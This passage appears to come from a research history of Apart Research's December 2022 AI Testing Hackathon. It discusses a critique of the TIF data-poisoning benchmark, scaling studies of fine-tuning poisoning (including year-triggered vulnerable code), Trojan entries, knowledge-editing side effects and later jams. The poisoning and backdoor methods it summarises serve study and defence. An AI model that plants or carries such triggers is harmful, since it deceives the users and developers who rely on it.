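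A reader commenting on the results post raised a more basic objection, that TIF measures how fast a model learns from new examples and treats slow learning as good. A model that answers 42 to everything would get the best possible score, because no amount of wrong data could change its answers. The reader proposed fine-tuning each model on poisoned data and, separately, on genuine data, and comparing how much it learns from each.

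An invented example shows how this could reverse a ranking. Models A and B both start at 70 per cent accuracy. The last row is the model that always answers 42. The reader didn't give a formula, so the final column uses one simple way to make the comparison.

| Model | Accuracy at start | After wrong answers | After correct answers | Loss | Gain | Gain minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 60 | 72 | 10 | 2 | −8 |
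| B | 70 | 50 | 95 | 20 | 25 | +5 |
| Always 42 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

TIF would rank A above B because A loses half as much. The reader's comparison puts B ahead because B learns more from correct answers than from wrong ones, while A hardly learns anything useful. But the useless model still ranks above A, so subtraction alone doesn't fully answer the objection. A benchmark would also have to require a minimum level of accuracy or multiply the robustness score by accuracy.

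The reader doubted that any model of the time could do better than the baseline, because a model might have no grounds for filtering out the poisoned examples. A model that is already good at arithmetic has grounds to reject an example that gives 7 + 5 as 13, but it has little left to learn from correct sums. On an unfamiliar task, a model has plenty to learn but cannot tell which examples are wrong. The comparison would be most informative on tasks that a model partly knows.

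No reply by the benchmark's four authors appears under the results post or on the submission page.

### Do larger models resist poisoning better?

If the objection is right, larger models should often do badly on a test like TIF, because they tend to learn more from each example. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of size in 24 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on sets of 5,000 examples, of which at most 2 per cent were harmful. One set contained answers to dangerous requests, another politically biased news, and the third code that was safe or vulnerable depending on the year in the prompt. They then measured how much of the bad behaviour each model had picked up, which is closer to misalignment than the loss of accuracy measured by TIF.

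Larger models were generally more vulnerable. After five passes through the data, the trend was statistically significant for the dangerous requests (p = 0.001) and the biased news (p = 0.022), but not for the code (p = 0.129). In Google's Gemma 2 family, however, larger versions were less vulnerable. Bowen and colleagues caution that the smallest version may just be unusually vulnerable, which would produce the same pattern even if the larger ones were not especially robust.

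Other results are more mixed. Bowen and colleagues describe two earlier experiments by Wan and colleagues on three sizes of one model. When the poisoned data taught the models to label negative texts as positive, the smallest did so 40 per cent of the time and the two larger ones nearly always. When the aim was to ruin performance on other tasks, which is closer to what TIF measures, the largest model was affected least. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested 22 models on poisoned preference data, the human or machine judgements that developers use to teach a model which of two answers is better. Larger models were not always more resilient, and the effect of size differed between model families. The share of poisoned data had a log-linear relationship with the effect of the attack, which supports TIF's decision to vary that share.

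Bowen and colleagues give two possible reasons why large models are more vulnerable. The models may learn more from each example, good or bad, or their safety training may be easier to undo. To tell these apart, the researchers suggest checking whether size affects harmful behaviour more than harmless behaviour. This is close to the comparison the reader had proposed for TIF.

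## Did any of the projects lead to later work?

No known paper, post or code release continues one of the five honoured projects and credits the hackathon. Two entries from the November 2022 jam did lead to papers, one of which acknowledges the event.

A later publication that acknowledges building on an entry is the clearest sign that the project continued. Similar research by the same people is weaker evidence, because they may have come to the subject some other way. Research by other people on the same subject is not evidence unless it acknowledges the entry. Most of the later work on CCS, inverse scaling, Trojans and data poisoning comes from people with no known connection to the event. A project with no known continuation may still have had one, because the team might have carried on in a thesis or a private code repository, or published without mentioning where the idea began.

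### The December entries

**Latent knowledge.** Duzan, David and Claybrough tested CCS on ambiguous moral cases. In the results post, Apart Research's judges wrote that they were "excited to see this work continue", but it isn't clear whether it did. No later publication on the subject by Duzan or Claybrough is known, and David's later work has not been traced.

Dumas, who was on a different winning team, later worked on CCS, which could easily be mistaken for a continuation of the ETHICS experiment. Dumas's *CV* lists an attempt, begun in October 2023, to apply CCS to reinforcement learning models, under Walter Laurito in a mentoring programme for alignment research. The CV doesn't mention the ETHICS experiment or its three authors. CCS was well known by then, and Dumas could have come across it in many places.

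**Token loss.** No later work by Foote on token loss trajectories is known. Foote published two papers with Apart colleagues in spring 2023, but they are about what individual neurons respond to and almost certainly grew out of Foote's November entry.

It is also unclear whether Chipping, Harding, Mannering and Selvaraj took their three inverse scaling tasks further. The results post gives only their initials and surnames, which makes them hard to trace. In 2023 Kran listed a project page on inverse scaling in code among examples of what Apart's publication process produces. The subject seems similar, but Kran didn't connect the page to any particular jam, and the December tasks involved letters, premises and equations rather than programming.

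**Trojans.** Dumas is the only honoured entrant known to have credited the event. Dumas's CV mentions the AI testing hackathon and lists the Trojan entry as fourth. The entry is also fourth in the results post, which suggests that Apart listed the winners in order of rank. None of the later projects on the CV continues the entry. They include the CCS work, an internship on reinforcement learning in summer 2023 and, from January 2024, research on whether language models represent "exclusive or" combinations of features, which are true when exactly one of two features is present.

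More recently, Dumas's LessWrong profile describes work on model diffing with Neel Nanda and Julian Minder. Model diffing means comparing two related models, such as a model before and after fine-tuning, to find what changed. This has some overlap with the Trojan entry, which used differences between weights to combine hidden behaviours, and a good method of model diffing might help expose a Trojan. But the profile doesn't link this work to the hackathon.

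The event wasn't Dumas's introduction to AI safety either. In the two preceding months, Dumas had attended an alignment hackathon run by the French organisation EffiSciences, a one-week alignment camp and Apart's November jam. Any effect of the December weekend would be hard to separate from that of these earlier events.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie stayed in AI safety and in contact with Apart. Apart Research's advertised programme for a January 2026 hackathon lists Segerie as a speaker and as executive director of CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. But Segerie was already organising a jam site in December 2022, so this career may not have resulted from the hackathon. Segerie is not known to have credited the event or returned to the Trojan benchmark. The submission page referred readers to a repository under Segerie's name for the latest version of the project's description, so the team may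 have revised its write-up after the deadline.

**Data poisoning.** No later version of TIF is known, nor is any later work by Wehner that credits the event. It is unclear whether Storm, van Graft or Hidayat continued the benchmark.

Work on the entry that Apart withheld as an information hazard could have continued privately. In its 2023 funding proposal, *Six-month support for a Program Manager*, Apart wrote that it retracts unsafe projects and talks to their teams about how to proceed. It counted two major cases in 13 hackathons but didn't identify them.

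### A November project that became a paper

For comparison, one winning team at the much larger November jam studied ROME, a method for changing a single fact stored in a language model. *Results from the interpretability hackathon* (2022) describes how the team edited a model so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. Any mention of the Louvre then tended to bring up Rome, even in unrelated sentences. For example, the model continued "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome".

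The team called this problem "loud facts". The existing test for an edit's side effects didn't catch it because the test's prompts contained no reminder of the edited fact. The team proposed a harder test that they predicted would catch it.

Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, built and ran such a test. They took questions about related facts that should have stayed the same and put the edited fact in front of each one. They then measured how often the model still gave the correct answer a higher probability than the answer introduced by the edit. These are the scores for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters:

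| Editing method | Old test (%) | New test (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 63 | 20 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 79 | 54 | 25 |
| ROME | 79 | 33 | 46 |
| MEMIT, an extension of ROME | 82 | 40 | 42 |

The unedited model also did worse on the new test, so the extra sentence is distracting in itself. But ROME and MEMIT lost more than twice as much as the unedited model, which supports the team's prediction. MEMIT had the fewest side effects on the old test, but simple fine-tuning did best on the new one.

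Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues state in their acknowledgements that they ran the first versions of their experiments at Apart's Interpretability Hackathon. They thank Jochem Hölscher, a member of the original team, for working on the experiments there. No later work is known to credit any of the honoured December projects in this way.

### Where Foote's later papers came from

Foote's November entry investigated what makes a neuron in a language model respond. It took a text that strongly activated the neuron and removed words until it had a short passage that still activated it. It then used BERT, a model that fills in missing words, to suggest substitutes, and tested which ones kept the neuron active.

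Both steps reappear in the tool described by Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *N2G*, published in April. The tool starts with up to 20 texts that strongly activate a neuron and works as follows:

1. Find the token with the highest activation and cut the text before it to the shortest stretch that keeps at least half of that activation.
2. Mask the remaining tokens one at a time to see which ones the neuron depends on.
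3. Replace the important tokens with BERT's suggestions and test the results.
4. Combine the examples into a graph that predicts which tokens in a new text will activate the neuron.

A longer paper, *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), followed in May. The researchers built a graph for every neuron in a six-layer model, which took about 48 hours on a single graphics processor. The graphs predicted neuron activations fairly well in the first layer and much less well in the last. On the tokens that activated the neurons, the average F1 score, which accounts for both missed activations and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.68 in the first layer to 0.37 in the last.

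Neither paper is known to credit a hackathon, and the acknowledgements in the May paper don't mention one. The link to the November entry therefore has to be inferred from the method, but the case for it is strong. Nanda, an interpretability researcher who judged the November jam with Kran, had offered to talk to Foote about turning the entry into a more robust tool, and then became a co-author. Nanda had also pointed out that it was a mistake to prune or replace words after the most active token, because the model reads from left to right and those words can't affect the neuron at that point. The April paper discards the later text for this reason.

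The December entry has much less in common with these papers. It followed groups of tokens through training, while the papers analyse a finished model and don't use loss. They overlap slightly because the December entry looked at the period when induction heads develop, and the May paper reports a neuron that responds to repeated sequences, the kind of pattern that induction heads continue. But Foote and colleagues found that neuron by searching their graphs for tokens that appeared both as triggers and as context, which doesn't require anything from the December project.

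Foote had won prizes at two consecutive jams and was listed under Apart by April. The second prize, in December, may have helped Foote indirectly, but there is no evidence either way, and Nanda's offer came before it.

The two November projects had a lot of help. Kran and Fazl Barez, both of Apart, and Ioannis Konstas, an academic researcher, co-authored all three papers. Nanda encouraged both entrants in the published comments and could judge the technical details. Belfield, Kran's fellow judge in December, worked on AI governance and was a less likely collaborator on a paper about probes or Trojans. Apart's staff may also have been too busy with the November projects to take on more. Two jams are too few to show how much any of this mattered.

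### Testing at later jams

Apart returned to related themes several times in 2023. The February jam was about scalable oversight, or supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check. The winning entry, described in *Automated Sandwiching and Quantifying Human LLM Cooperation* (2023), used a smaller model in place of a non-expert human to question a larger model and try to get correct answers from it. The team tried two ways of doing this on 163 test questions, with negative results.

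Another February project had a similar theme to the December entry on counting letters. Ingrid Backman, Asta Rassmussen and Klara Nielsen tested whether five OpenAI models could spell words backwards, using six kinds of prompt. They asked, among other things, whether this was an inverse scaling problem, and found that the more advanced models generally did better. The project shares no authors with the December entry, and the results post doesn't mention the December event.

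In April, at a second interpretability jam, one team looked for tipping points in a model's learning, a subject close to Foote's token loss project. Apart Research announced the next jam for 26 May, on safety verification and benchmarks, two of the four areas it had set in December. The one-line announcement doesn't mention the December event.

*π Benchmarks for safety*, a notebook submitted to the ninth Alignment Jam, which was about safety benchmarks, asked whether researchers could test a model's safety by examining its neurons, for example by looking for ones associated with ill intent. This resembles the judges' suggestion in December that Foote's work could become a testing suite. But the notebook's opening questions are about neurons and model editing, the subjects of the two November projects, not token loss.

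The November 2023 jam was on evaluations, or "evals", which test what AI systems can do and how they behave. Into AI Safety's *HACKATHON*, a podcast made by one of the teams, follows the team as it chooses a project. One idea was to write new questions for existing benchmarks, which can show whether a model does well only on questions it may have seen in training. The podcast comes from participants, so it doesn't establish whether Apart saw the event as a successor to the December 2022 jam. In a funding proposal from earlier in 2023, Apart said it chose evals, safety benchmarking and its other planned topics because they were important, relevant to future research and approachable. The proposal doesn't mention the December jam.

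Apart therefore doesn't seem to have linked any of these events to the AI Testing Hackathon. LessWrong's list of posts from the jams has 11 items up to April 2024, and the only one about the December event is its results post. But the list leaves out the February 2023 results, which are on LessWrong's *Apart Research* page, so the lack of a follow-up post on the list is not strong evidence that there was no later work.

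### Apart's publication figures

In its 2023 proposal, Apart Research wrote that its hackathons had led to research in reputable academic venues. At the time, it counted over 900 participants and 168 projects across 13 hackathons. Its Apart Lab programme helped selected teams finish and publish their work. Kran named Foote's paper and a talk on the limits of memory editing among the results of the publication process, but didn't say which hackathon each came from.

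One of the organisers in London said that OpenAI's blog had cited a team's work from a hackathon there. London was a jam site in November 2022 but not in December, so that work didn't come from the AI Testing Hackathon.

By early 2026, Apart Research was advertising more than 6,000 participants, 55 events and 22 peer-reviewed papers, an average of 0.4 papers per event. We can't tell from these totals whether the December 2022 hackathon led to any of the papers. If each paper came from one event, at least 33 events produced none, so a hackathon without a paper would be normal for the series. The papers could also be concentrated in a few events, or in later years when Apart had more staff to help.

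The figures are even less informative about careers. Kran wrote in 2023 that participants in Apart's programmes had found jobs at Apart, Oxford and the evaluation group ARC Evals, but that Apart had lacked the capacity to track everyone.

### How much a weekend can produce

Kran later advised other organisers to make research hackathons last at least two days but no longer than a weekend. One-day events had worked for brainstorming but had never been long enough for an original project. Longer events put off people who had only the weekend free, because they expected to lose to teams that could also work on weekdays. Kran had also found that people given three weeks spent much less time on their projects than people given a weekend.

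In Kran's experience, teams often had no working code or settled idea on Sunday morning and still produced a prize-winning project by the deadline. A December team that settled on its idea at eleven on Sunday would have had seven hours left to run the experiment and write the report. Kran said the aim was to produce original pilot papers that could stand on their own. Even with experienced co-authors, the two November projects took about five or six months to go from pilot to paper.
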